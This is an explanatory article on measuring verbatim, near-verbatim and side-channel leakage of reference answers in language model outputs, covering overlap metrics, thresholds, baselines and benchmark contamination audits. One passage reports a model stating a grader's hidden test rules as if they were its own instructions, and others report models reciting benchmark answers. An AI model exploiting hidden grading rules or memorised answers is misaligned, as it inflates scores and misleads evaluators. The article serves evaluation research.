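# Measuring Verbatim and Side-Channel Leakage of Reference Answers in Model Outputs

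## Reference answers, how they leak, and how overlap is computed

A reference answer is the stored correct answer or solution to a question, which people or programs compare other answers against. Examples include a teacher's answer key and the solutions to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers score language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece). Several uses of these models only work if the reference answer stays out of the output. A tutoring program may hold the full solution to an exercise that the pupil should solve alone, and a model that comments on student work may be given the answer key. A benchmark score also means little if the model has memorised the solutions.

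Leakage occurs when an output gives its reader information about the reference answer that the reader would not have had if the model had no access to that answer. A model that works out a problem by itself has leaked nothing, even if its output matches the reference answer word for word. Measuring leakage therefore requires both finding traces of the reference answer in an output and estimating how much of the match would have occurred anyway.

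The easiest way to look for traces of leakage is to count the words that the output and the reference answer share. These counts are also easy to explain, but they can mislead, and an eight-word sentence is enough to show how.

### How the answer gets in

Reference answers reach a model either through its training data or through the text that it reads just before it replies.

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and their solutions also appear. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an input leak, where only the question appears in the training data, from an input-output leak, where the question appears with its answer. Only an input-output leak gives the model a reference answer to reveal. The paper uses "leak" for benchmark data entering the training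 data, whereas here it means a reference answer appearing in the model's output. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it contained an answer.

The other route is the model's context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages it reads before replying. Here someone supplies the answer deliberately. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt problems with checkable answers and a teacher model comment on each failed attempt. On mathematics problems, the teacher received either no extra information, the final answer, or the complete solution, and its prompt always included an instruction not to reveal the final answer.

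The context route allows much cleaner experiments because a researcher can delete the answer from the context, run the same model again and compare the outputs. Removing an answer from a trained model is harder, and Xu and colleagues rule out retraining each model under examination as too expensive.

### How the answer gets out

A verbatim leak occurs when the output contains the reference answer, or a long piece of it, word for word. For example, a tutoring program might paste a sentence from the answer key into its hint.

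A leak is near-verbatim when a few words of the pasted sentence have been changed. The pupil learns just as much from it, but a search for the exact sentence finds nothing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a search can miss in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the training data, estimated the probability that the model would continue it correctly, and counted the passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42 percent of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word and 2.57 percent were extractable with a small number of edits allowed, so exact matching missed more than four in ten of the extractable passages.

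An indirect leak implies the answer without stating it. For example, a quiz host might hint at "Vienna" by saying "the city where Mozart died", or a tutor might rule out three of four options. Researchers differ on how much of this to count. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) checks hints for mathematics problems with an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether a text reveals the answer. The judge is instructed to count any value or expression mathematically equivalent to the answer, so "3 × 17" reveals 51. It is told not to count methods or partial set-ups that stop short of the final value, however little work remains for the reader. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it is narrower than the definition of leakage above.

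A side-channel leak reveals information through some property of the output other than what it says. For example, if a teacher reads out true-or-false questions and always slows down before the false ones, pupils can pass the test without knowing the subject. For a language model, the property could be the length of a reply, its layout, or an action the model chooses. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) points out that the judges in privacy benchmarks look for secrets stated verbatim, paraphrased or directly implied, but don't examine length, formatting or style, which can also vary with the secret. The secrets in that paper were private data, such as numbers held in the context. An answer key can leak in the same way, and neither such a judge nor a count of shared words would detect it.

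### What counts as the same word

Before counting shared words, a program normalises the text so that superficial differences don't prevent matches. Typically it converts capitals to lowercase, strips punctuation and splits the text into tokens, the units it compares. Without this step, "Vienna," with a comma and "Vienna" without one are different strings, so punctuation can lower the overlap score of a copied sentence.

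Short answers need more cleaning than sentences do. To decide whether a student model had solved a language puzzle, Cupiał and colleagues lowercased both answers, removed simple typesetting commands and common opening phrases, and allowed loose matches for bracketed options, quotation marks and trailing question marks. But stripping all punctuation goes too far, because it turns 1.5 into 15 and −3 into 3 and so makes different numbers match.

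The choice of token also affects the score. Most overlap measures compare words, some compare the word pieces that language models use internally, and a few compare single characters. Characters are a poor choice for distinguishing copying from coincidence, because even two random strings of letters share a common subsequence (letters in the same order, gaps allowed) whose length is a steady fraction of the strings' length. That fraction shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the alphabet's size. Chance overlap is lower with words because a vocabulary is far larger than an alphabet, but common words such as "the" and "in" keep it well above zero.

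### Runs of consecutive words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A text of m words contains m − n + 1 of them, so an eight-word sentence has seven 2-grams (bigrams) and five 4-grams. The n-gram overlap is the fraction of the reference answer's n-grams that also occur in the output. When n is small, ordinary phrases such as "in the" produce many matches, but increasing n makes the overlap more sensitive to small edits, because changing one word can remove up to n matches.

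*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) computes a coverage score, the share of a text's tokens that lie inside a matching run of at least L tokens. Each token counts once, even if it belongs to several matching runs, and every token in a run longer than L counts.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) divides its length by the length of the target text to get the share of the target covered by a single unbroken copy. For claims about whole books, it also discards very short matching blocks, because two texts can share a few words by coincidence. The longest common substring is a strict measure because a single inserted word splits a copied passage in two, and only the longer piece counts.

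### The longest common subsequence

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An inserted word doesn't break the match, so the LCS is the natural choice for detecting near-verbatim leaks.

Programs find it by dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem first and building the large one from them. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output. Then:

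- L(i, j) = 0, if i = 0 or j = 0
- L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if word i of the reference equals word j of the output
- L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), otherwise

If the last words of the two pieces match, they extend the best match of everything before them by one. If they differ, at least one of them is useless for the match, so the program drops each in turn and keeps the better result. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives this recurrence with a pair of four-word sentences, "police killed the gunman" as the reference and "police kill the gunman" as the text to score. Filled in row by row, the table of values looks like this:

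| | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives the length of the LCS, which is three words, "police the gunman". "Killed" and "kill" do not match unless a normalisation step first reduces words to their stems. For a reference of m words and an output of n words, the program computes each of the table's m × n cells once.

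Levenshtein edit distance, a closely related measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The two police sentences are one substitution apart. Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as near-verbatim if this distance is within a fixed tolerance.

### Which length to divide by

A raw LCS of six words means one thing for an eight-word answer and another for a page-long solution, so the length needs a divisor. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers devised for grading machine-written summaries, offers three versions. With L for the length of the LCS, m for the number of words in the reference and n for the number in the output:

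- recall = L / m
- precision = L / n
- F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2L / (m + n)

In simplified form, the F-score is the LCS divided by the average length of the two texts, although some implementations give recall extra weight. *DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the equally weighted form to test whether models had memorised its benchmark, but counts characters instead of words. It also reports a word overlap ratio, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the reference.

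Recall is the overlap score to use for leakage. Suppose a tutoring program writes a 200-word reply that includes an eight-word reference answer verbatim. If nothing else in the reply counts as a match, recall is 8/8, or 1, precision is 8/200, or 0.04, and the F-score is 16/208, or about 0.08. Precision and the F-score are close to zero even though the pupil has read the entire answer, and a model could lower both further by writing a longer reply.

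The same problem affects other scores that depend on the length of the output. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) measures how much of a retrieved document a model reveals, and reports ROUGE-L, an edit-distance score and BLEU-1. BLEU-1, a machine translation metric, is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. It cannot exceed 0.04 on the 200-word reply. These scores work acceptably when the output and the protected text are about the same length, but badly when a long reply contains a short answer, as a tutor's usually does.

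Recall also has weaknesses. The one-word reply "Vienna" scores only 1/8 against an eight-word sentence about where and when a treaty was signed, although it reveals half of the sentence's information. Long replies can score too high because they are more likely to contain "the", "was" and "in" in the right order by chance.

### One sentence, three outputs

Take as the reference answer "The treaty was signed in Vienna in 1815", and compare three outputs with it.

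Output A repeats the sentence exactly.

Output B reads, "It was concluded in the Austrian capital in the year of Waterloo." Anyone who knows a little history can infer both the place and the date from this.

Output C reads, "The treaty was not signed in Paris in 1814." This rules out one city and one year but does not reveal the answer.

After lowercasing, and with the final full stops removed, the scores come out as follows.

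| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | yes | yes | no |
| LCS, in words | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| LCS recall | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| LCS precision | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L F-score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Longest common substring ÷ reference length | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4-grams of the reference found | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Output B shares "was", "in" and "in" with the reference, in that order, and none of these words carries any of the answer. Output C shares "the treaty was signed in … in", which is every word of the reference except the two informative ones. The LCS gives every word the same weight, so a matching "in" counts as much as a matching "Vienna".

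The 4-gram count does better on C, because "not" and "Paris" break up every run of four words, but it does no better on B. The error returns with 2-grams, since C contains three of the reference's seven and B contains none. Counting characters makes the error on C larger, because C shares 33 of the reference's 39 characters in order, including spaces, for a recall of 0.85.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

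Classifying outputs by score requires a threshold, the value above which an output counts as a leak. Wan and colleagues chose 0.7 for a composite of three similarity scores. Applying the same threshold to LCS recall correctly flags output A. It also flags output C, which scores 0.75 but is not a leak (a false positive), and misses output B, which scores 0.375 but is a leak (a false negative).

Changing the threshold would not fix this, because C scores higher than B and any threshold low enough to catch B also catches C. Tuning can only trade one kind of error for the other, since it doesn't change how the outputs are ranked.

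If the scores rank outputs reasonably well, one can set the threshold so that only a fixed share of outputs known to be harmless exceeds it. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which tests a detector for attempts to extract protected text from a model's context, sets that share, the false-positive rate, at 5 percent. At that setting, the detector caught at least 87.1 percent of the true cases for every model and test set. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common leaks are. If ten of 1,000 outputs leak, a detector with those rates would raise about nine correct alarms and about fifty false ones.

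Many papers skip this step and pick a round number. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 chunks of video subtitles, finds no similarity of 0.8 or more on any of four measures, and concludes that direct reuse of the training text cannot explain the test results. One of the measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The chunks are up to 220 tokens long. If a chunk with 120 distinct words contained an entire question with 20, their Jaccard similarity would be 20/120, or about 0.17. The measure could not have reached 0.8 against text that much longer than the question, even if the text included the question verbatim. The comparison with the training questions, which are presumably of similar length,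 is more informative, but it would still miss a rewording as thorough as output B.

Xu and colleagues argue that a universal threshold is hard to set for leaks through training data, because the right value depends on the model's size, how its developers trained it and what else was in the data.

### Answers of one word

Many reference answers are not sentences at all. Suppose that the answer to a mathematics problem is 51.

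A single token such as "51" contains no 4-grams, so its 4-gram overlap is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. LCS recall is defined, but it can only be 100 percent, if "51" appears anywhere in the output, or zero, if it doesn't. "Turn to page 51" therefore scores 100 percent, while "fifty-one" and "three times seventeen" score zero. Because these are the only possible scores, moving the threshold between them does not change the result.

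Chance matches are also common. Suppose a worked hint mentions 20 different two-digit numbers. If the answer were equally likely to be any of the 90 two-digit numbers, the hint would contain it by chance more than one time in five. Chance matches are even more likely with multiple-choice questions, where the entire reference answer may be the letter B.

Researchers have responded by checking the text around the number. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies how the written reasoning of one model helps another. For problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers, it counts an answer as leaked when it appears as a separate number, so 151 does not count as 51. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a trace may paraphrase the answer, it uses an LLM judge. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has stricter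 rules for mathematics. The number must appear either inside the box that conventionally marks a final answer, which accounts for 46.8 percent of the matches, or after a phrase such as "the answer should be". These rules exclude the page numbers and most of the intermediate results, but they also miss sentences like "which leaves 51 apples", which can give the solution away.

### Baselines

A score of 0.75, or a match on "51", is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the result of the same measurement when nothing has leaked. To get the baseline, the reference answer is withheld from the model or swapped for another one.

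In the feedback experiment of Cupiał and colleagues, the teacher that received no answer provides a baseline. An LLM judge checked the teachers' comments on mathematics and language problems and found leaks in no more than 5 percent of them under any condition. The judge found fewer when the teacher had no extra information than when it had the answer or the solution. Because the uninformed teachers had no key, any leaks reported for them are either the judge's mistakes or cases in which the teacher solved the problem and gave the result away. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of leakage from the key.

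*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether hints leak answers by training small text classifiers to pick the correct option of a multiple-choice question, once from the options alone and once from the options and the generated hint. The options-only control is a stricter baseline than the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing, because the wording of the options can itself give away the answer. With the hint, the classifiers were never significantly more accurate than either baseline.

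Co-derivation occurs when two texts match because both were worked out from the same question, without access to each other. It can greatly inflate leakage estimates based on word overlap. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) found that raw 4-gram overlap put leakage at 84 percent for a masked model, even though most of the shared wording came from legitimate co-derivation.

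When answers reached a model through its training data, researchers usually have no copy of the model trained without them, so they have to vary the text instead. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each benchmark three times, then compared how well a model predicts the original and the paraphrases. In their illustration, a model correctly completes 38.47 percent of the tested five-token runs in the original and 21.52 percent in the paraphrases. The paraphrase score is the baseline, and the 16.95-point gap above it needs explaining. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT's own phrasing habits can make a paraphrase easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory.

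## Memorised text: benchmark answers and books

A model that has memorised a text from its training data tends to repeat the original wording, so overlap metrics should work better on memorised text than on other leaks. They still need a threshold, and a badly chosen one can make a benchmark look uncontaminated when the test had little chance of detecting memorisation.

### A composite score with a round threshold

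DeepResearch Arena is a benchmark of more than 10,000 open-ended research tasks, which a language model wrote from transcripts of over 200 academic seminars. To check that the eight models they tested had not seen the tasks in training, Wan and colleagues split 100 tasks near the middle, gave the models the first half of each, and compared their continuations with the second half. The tasks have no stored answer, so this tests for memorised questions, but the same comparison would work with a reference answer in place of the second half.

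The score combines three similarities, each between 0 and 1:

composite = 0.4 × string similarity + 0.4 × TF-IDF cosine + 0.2 × word overlap

String similarity is the character-based LCS F-score, and word overlap is the word overlap ratio, both defined earlier. A task counts as potentially leaked if its composite score exceeds 0.7.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight than common ones. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as more texts in a collection contain the word. The factor is commonly log(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. Nearly every English text contains "in", so its factor is close to zero. A word found in 10 of 1,000 texts has a factor of log 100, or about 4.6.

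Each text then becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the weights have the same proportions and 0 if no word has a nonzero weight in both texts.

This partly corrects the LCS's error on the treaty sentence. Suppose "the", "was", "not" and "in" have zero weight and the other words all have equal weight. "The treaty was not signed in Paris in 1814" then shares two of its four weighted words with the reference, so the cosine is 0.5, whereas the LCS recall was 0.75. The composite is about 0.67, and the sentence correctly stays below the threshold. But the paraphrase about the Austrian capital and Waterloo, which reveals the answer, shares no weighted word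 with the reference, so its cosine is zero and its composite cannot reach 0.5.

The cosine and the word overlap ignore word order, so both would equal 1 for a continuation that had all the right words in a different order. With a string similarity of 0.2, the composite would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, and the task would pass as clean. The example is somewhat artificial, because two English texts of equal length usually share more than a fifth of their characters in order by chance.

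A long continuation is a more realistic problem. If it contains the second half word for word but is k times as long as that half, string similarity falls to 2/(1 + k). At k = 7 this is 0.25, and the composite cannot exceed 0.7 even if the cosine and word overlap are perfect. In the paper's example task, the second half has about 150 characters, so a continuation seven times as long would have about 1,050. Wan and colleagues allowed up to 500 tokens, roughly twice that length, so a model could have recited the missing half perfectly, kept writing, and still been counted as clean.

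Wan and colleagues give weak reasons for the 0.7 threshold. They describe the three weights in their composite score as heuristic. For the threshold, they cite two 2021 studies of memorised training data in which, they say, similarities of at least 0.7 often corresponded to memorised text. But the composite is their own, and 0.7 on it needn't mean the same as 0.7 on another similarity scale. They also call the threshold conservative because it keeps false positives low, which is cautious when claiming that a model has memorised text. But they wanted to show that the benchmark was clean, and a lower threshold would have been more cautious for that purpose because it misses fewer leaks.

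No task exceeded 0.7 for any model, and the average composites ranged from 9.4 to 14.8 percent. The averages are more informative than the absence of alarms because four of the eight tested models can serve as a baseline. Those four carry dates in March or April 2025, while the version of Claude that wrote the tasks carries a date in May 2025, so developers trained the four before the wording of the tasks existed. Their composites average 11.9 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for the other four. This small gap gives little sign of memorisation, although an average could hide a few leaked tasks.

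The models also may not have been continuing the text at all. In the printed example, the model began a new sentence, "To assess the effectiveness of …", instead of finishing the one that had been cut off. *Extracting books from production language models* points out that conversational models seldom complete a cut-off sentence, so the test is generally ineffective on them even when they have memorised the text.

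### Planting leaks to calibrate a threshold

Researchers can leak some answers on purpose and count how many a given threshold catches. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) does this with four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

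For each model and benchmark, they selected 600 questions that the model both answered wrongly and predicted unusually poorly, so it was unlikely to have seen them before. They then trained the model on 300 of these questions ten times and held out the other 300. Every detection method had to tell the two groups apart.

Hidayat and colleagues adapt their n-gram method from Xu and colleagues, who choose five starting points in the combined text of a question and its answer, give the model everything before each point, and check whether it produces the next few tokens exactly. Hidayat and colleagues instead have the model generate whole answer options and compute the share it reproduces. They flag a question if this share reaches the threshold, so with four options and a threshold of 0.25, one reproduced option is enough.

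They compared it with three other methods. The permutation method flags a question if the model assigns a higher probability to the original order of the options than to any reordering. A variant that needs less computation compares the options only two at a time. The semi-half method keeps only the last seven words of the question and flags it if the model still answers correctly.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall using the same formula as the ROUGE-L F-score. Precision here is the share of flagged questions that were among the 300 planted ones, and recall is the share of planted questions that the method flagged. The last row of the table is a reference point calculated for flagging all 600 questions, which gives a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent.

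| Method | F1 on MMLU, four models | F1 on HellaSwag, four models |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram, threshold 0.25 | 81.9–88.2 | 96.0–100 |
| Permutation, all orders | 78.6–85.1 | 77.7–96.2 |
| Permutation, pairs of options | 82.7–86.6 | 87.9–96.8 |
| Semi-half | 50.5–68.6 | 60.9–71.0 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The semi-half method does about as well as flagging everything. The n-gram method has the highest F1 on HellaSwag for all four models. On MMLU it has the highest F1 for only one model, and a permutation method is slightly ahead for the other three.

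A threshold of 0.25 was generally the best or close to it across settings. On MMLU, 0.5 did better, though F1 stayed above 80 percent at 0.25. On HellaSwag, the choice hardly mattered for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, which scored 100 percent at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and slightly less at 1.0. But for Qwen2.5-7B, F1 fell sharply as the threshold rose. Someone who calibrated on Llama alone might have chosen 0.75 and then missed many of the leaks in Qwen. This supports the warning by Xu and colleagues that no single threshold suits every model.

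These F1 scores are probably higher than the method would achieve on real leaks. The models had just been trained on the planted questions ten times, whereas a real benchmark question may appear once among trillions of tokens. Xu and colleagues trained a model on benchmark data to test their method, and they describe such a simulation as an upper bound. Leaked questions also made up half of the test set, and when leaks are rarer, a larger share of the questions flagged as leaked are false positives.

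Hidayat and colleagues then ran the n-gram method on the full benchmarks. For DeepSeek, it flagged 35 percent of MMLU but only 0.17 percent of HellaSwag. They suggest that MMLU is more likely to be in training data because it is widely used, but note that the method is sensitive to the length of the options. Many MMLU options are a single word or number, which a model can guess, while HellaSwag's are whole phrases or sentences. At a threshold of 0.25, one lucky guess is enough to flag a question.

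### Requiring the question, the options and the answer

Guessing is a much less likely explanation when a model reproduces an entire test item. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it after its answer. The researchers let the models continue, and some wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, along with the answers.

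They then compared the extra text with the benchmark's test set under three criteria:

- L1 requires the complete question.
- L2 requires the question and everything that comes with it, such as the answer options or a reading passage.
- L3 requires all of that and the reference answer.

The comparison ignores capitalisation, spacing and the order of the options. Paraphrases, equivalent formulas and working programs that differ from the reference program don't count as matches, so the comparison would miss test questions that a model had learned in rephrased form.

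The table gives the share of each test set that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced under each criterion. The last column gives the L3 figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

| Benchmark | ERNIE, L1 | ERNIE, L2 | ERNIE, L3 | DeepSeek, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval+ (same questions, more tests) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
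| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 89.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 44.6% | 37.9% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 17.1% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% |

MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, reproduced 73.8 percent of HumanEval under L3. On every other benchmark except WinoGrande it stayed below 8 percent.

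To guard against chance matches, Qin and colleagues excluded the question in the prompt and the solved examples, since the model could simply copy those. They also counted a match only when all the required parts occurred together in one generated item, so that a question could not be matched with an answer from a later item. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday practical problems, all four models matched between 0.9 and 4.7 percent of the questions under L1, which requires only the question to match, but none matched any item when the two proposed solutions also had to match.

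WinoGrande is the exception because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence in the prompt can construct the other without having memorised it. All four models reproduced between 12.6 and 14.4 percent of this benchmark, including the two with few matches elsewhere. The researchers therefore don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

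Other details of the outputs are hard to explain by chance. After one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote out the questions that follow it in the test set, in order, and 14 of the next 15 matched completely. Both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a HumanEval problem with the original's misspelling "examble".

The two HumanEval rows show how much the result of a strict criterion depends on the stored copy of the answer. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced nearly every question of both benchmarks, but its L3 rate was 96.3 percent on HumanEval and 6.1 percent on HumanEval+. It had probably memorised the original programs. Anyone who checked its output only against the HumanEval+ programs would have concluded that few answers had leaked.

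L3 is also weaker evidence for some benchmarks than for others. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so a word-for-word copy of the reference program is strong evidence of memory. For a multiple-choice item, L3 only requires the right option after the recited question, and the model may have worked that out. ERNIE answers 98.6 percent of OpenBookQA questions correctly in an ordinary test, so requiring the correct answer there adds very little evidence of memory. The evidence is stronger on GPQA, where ERNIE gave the correct answer to 91 percent of the items it had recited with their options (34.6 out of 37.9), although its ordinary score is only 59 percent.

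To estimate how far leaks inflate a benchmark score, Qin and colleagues recompute it with every L3 item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, the resulting "Anti-Hack" score is 76.48 for DeepSeek, down from 77.95, and 68.55 for ERNIE, down from 85.17, which moves ERNIE from first to last of the four models. The adjustment is crude because it assumes that a model could not have answered any of the recited questions without memory. It reduces ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6 to 14.2, but the same figures imply that ERNIE answered 97 percent of the unrecited questions correctly, so either it can do elementary science or it had memorised those questions too and did not recite them.

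Judging by the figures, ERNIE solved 76 percent of the recited GPQA questions and 50 percent of the rest. This 26-point gap is a better indication of how much memorisation helped, though the recited questions may also be easier.

Another part of the audit looked for the hidden rules of a grading program in model outputs. Exact matching was no use here because a model can put a rule in its own words, so the researchers used an LLM judge. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Moonshot AI model, sometimes stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers had it list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, it included all four vocal ranges that only the hidden tests mention. While solving tasks normally, it stated at least one apparent hidden rule in nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor, used as a baseline, did so in one.

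### Matching blocks in a whole book

Requiring a complete match is too strict for a text with tens of thousands of words, because a single changed comma would break it. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is too lenient, because common words alone can make it long. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so two unrelated novels of 80,000 words have a common subsequence of about 4,000 words that are all "the".

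*Extracting books from production language models* therefore counts only long stretches of matching text and allows small interruptions. The procedure works as follows:

1. Split the book and the output into words and find the longest run of words that they share. Repeat the search in the text before it and in the text after it until no matches remain. This gives an ordered list of matching blocks.
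2. Merge two neighbouring blocks if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text, and if the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. Discard every block with fewer than 20 words.
4. Merge again with more tolerance, allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three.
5. Discard every block with fewer than 100 words.

A merged block's length includes only the matching words, not those in the gaps. Near-verbatim recall is the total length of the remaining blocks divided by the length of the book.

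For example, two matching blocks of 60 and 45 words might be separated by four unmatched words in the book and three in the output. The gap is too wide for the first merge, but both blocks are long enough to pass the first filter. The second merge joins them into a block of 105 words, which is long enough to count. If the second block had only 35 words, the merged block would have 95 and the program would discard all of it.

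Near-verbatim recall of the first Harry Potter novel in individual runs was 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1. The settings differed from model to model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. A low percentage can still mean a lot of copied text. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent amounts to about 3,200 words, including one block of 821 words. Grok 3's recall of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, was 1.3 percent, or about 3,700 words.

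The researchers accepted that the procedure would miss some copying. If an output repeated a book in runs of 19 words, with three changed words after each run, the first filter would discard everything and recall would be zero, even though 86 percent of the words were unchanged. The procedure can also miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

The recall measure does not count retelling. GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* had a recall of zero, yet it followed the opening of the novel with the same characters and events. Where the book has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", the output has "A shadow emerged from the trees". Zero is correct for a measure of copied wording, but the measure would miss the leak if the plot were the protected answer.

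The main argument that the block procedure avoids false positives is that it requires long matches. Earlier researchers accepted exact matches of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, as proof of memorisation, and a minimum of 100 words is much stricter, even with small gaps allowed. The researchers also had a control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained. But none of the models could continue its opening sentences, so the researchers never produced a long output to compare with the novel, and the procedure's false-positive rate remains unmeasured.

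### The probability of a nearly exact copy

Block matching evaluates one output, but a model that chooses its words partly at random may copy a passage on one attempt and change it on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a model given a 50-token opening will produce the 50 tokens that follow it.

The probability that a model copies a 50-token continuation exactly is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct next token. To reach the threshold of one in a thousand, the correct tokens need an average probability of about 0.87.

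The probability of a near-verbatim copy is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within a fixed edit distance of the original (five in the main experiments). There are too many of these to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by at most two substitutions. One could instead sample continuations from the model and count the near-copies, but a reliable estimate at the one-in-a-thousand threshold takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

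The researchers' solution is a form of beam search, which builds continuations one token at a time. At each step, the search extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the best 20 results. At the last step, it keeps all the extensions, up to 800, and adds up the exact probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of such near-copies, because the search may miss some but never counts anything else. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts.

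Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Always choosing the most probable next token gives a slightly different text, which has a probability of 0.148. The near-copies found by the search have a combined probability of at least 0.716. A test for exact copies would therefore find a match in about one attempt in seven, even though the model would produce a near-copy in at least seven attempts out of ten.

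The difference can be even greater. Cooper and colleagues found 4,324 extractable passages of the novel in the larger Llama 2 70B, and 1,606 of them reached the threshold only when near-copies were counted. For 1,289 of these, the probability of an exact copy was zero. The model samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it cannot produce the exact text if even one correct token falls outside that group. The near-copies of the 1,606 passages had an average probability of 0.086, 86 times the threshold.

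Many of the edits are trivial. In one passage the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777. Ordinary normalisation before the comparison would recover some of these cases without using edit distance. The researchers suggest that some of the variation may come from training on several editions of the novel.

Allowing five edits could also have produced false positives, so the researchers repeated the measurement for the OLMo 2 models on 5,000 Wikipedia passages that are newer than the models' training data. Extraction rates stayed close to zero at every tolerance from zero to five edits, so the extra matches for 50-token passages are good evidence of memorisation.

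The same tolerance of five edits in 50 tokens would not work for short reference answers, because a few edits can change the answer's meaning. "The treaty was not signed in Paris in 1814" is three word edits away from "The treaty was signed in Vienna in 1815", and one edit turns 51 into 57. Scaling the tolerance to length would allow one edit per ten tokens, so an eight-word answer would be allowed none and would have to match exactly.

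## Rephrased benchmark problems and embedding similarity

All the measures so far compare words or characters, so they miss text that has been thoroughly reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that paraphrased test questions passed n-gram filters and still raised the scores of models trained on them. Braun (2026) concludes from their work in *Excess Separability* that searching for shared words cannot be a complete solution, even with access to all the training data.

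Some researchers still rely on such searches. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider contamination of their model-written training problems unlikely because the problems share almost no runs of 8 or 13 words with two benchmarks. To catch paraphrases, researchers most often propose comparing embeddings instead of words.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

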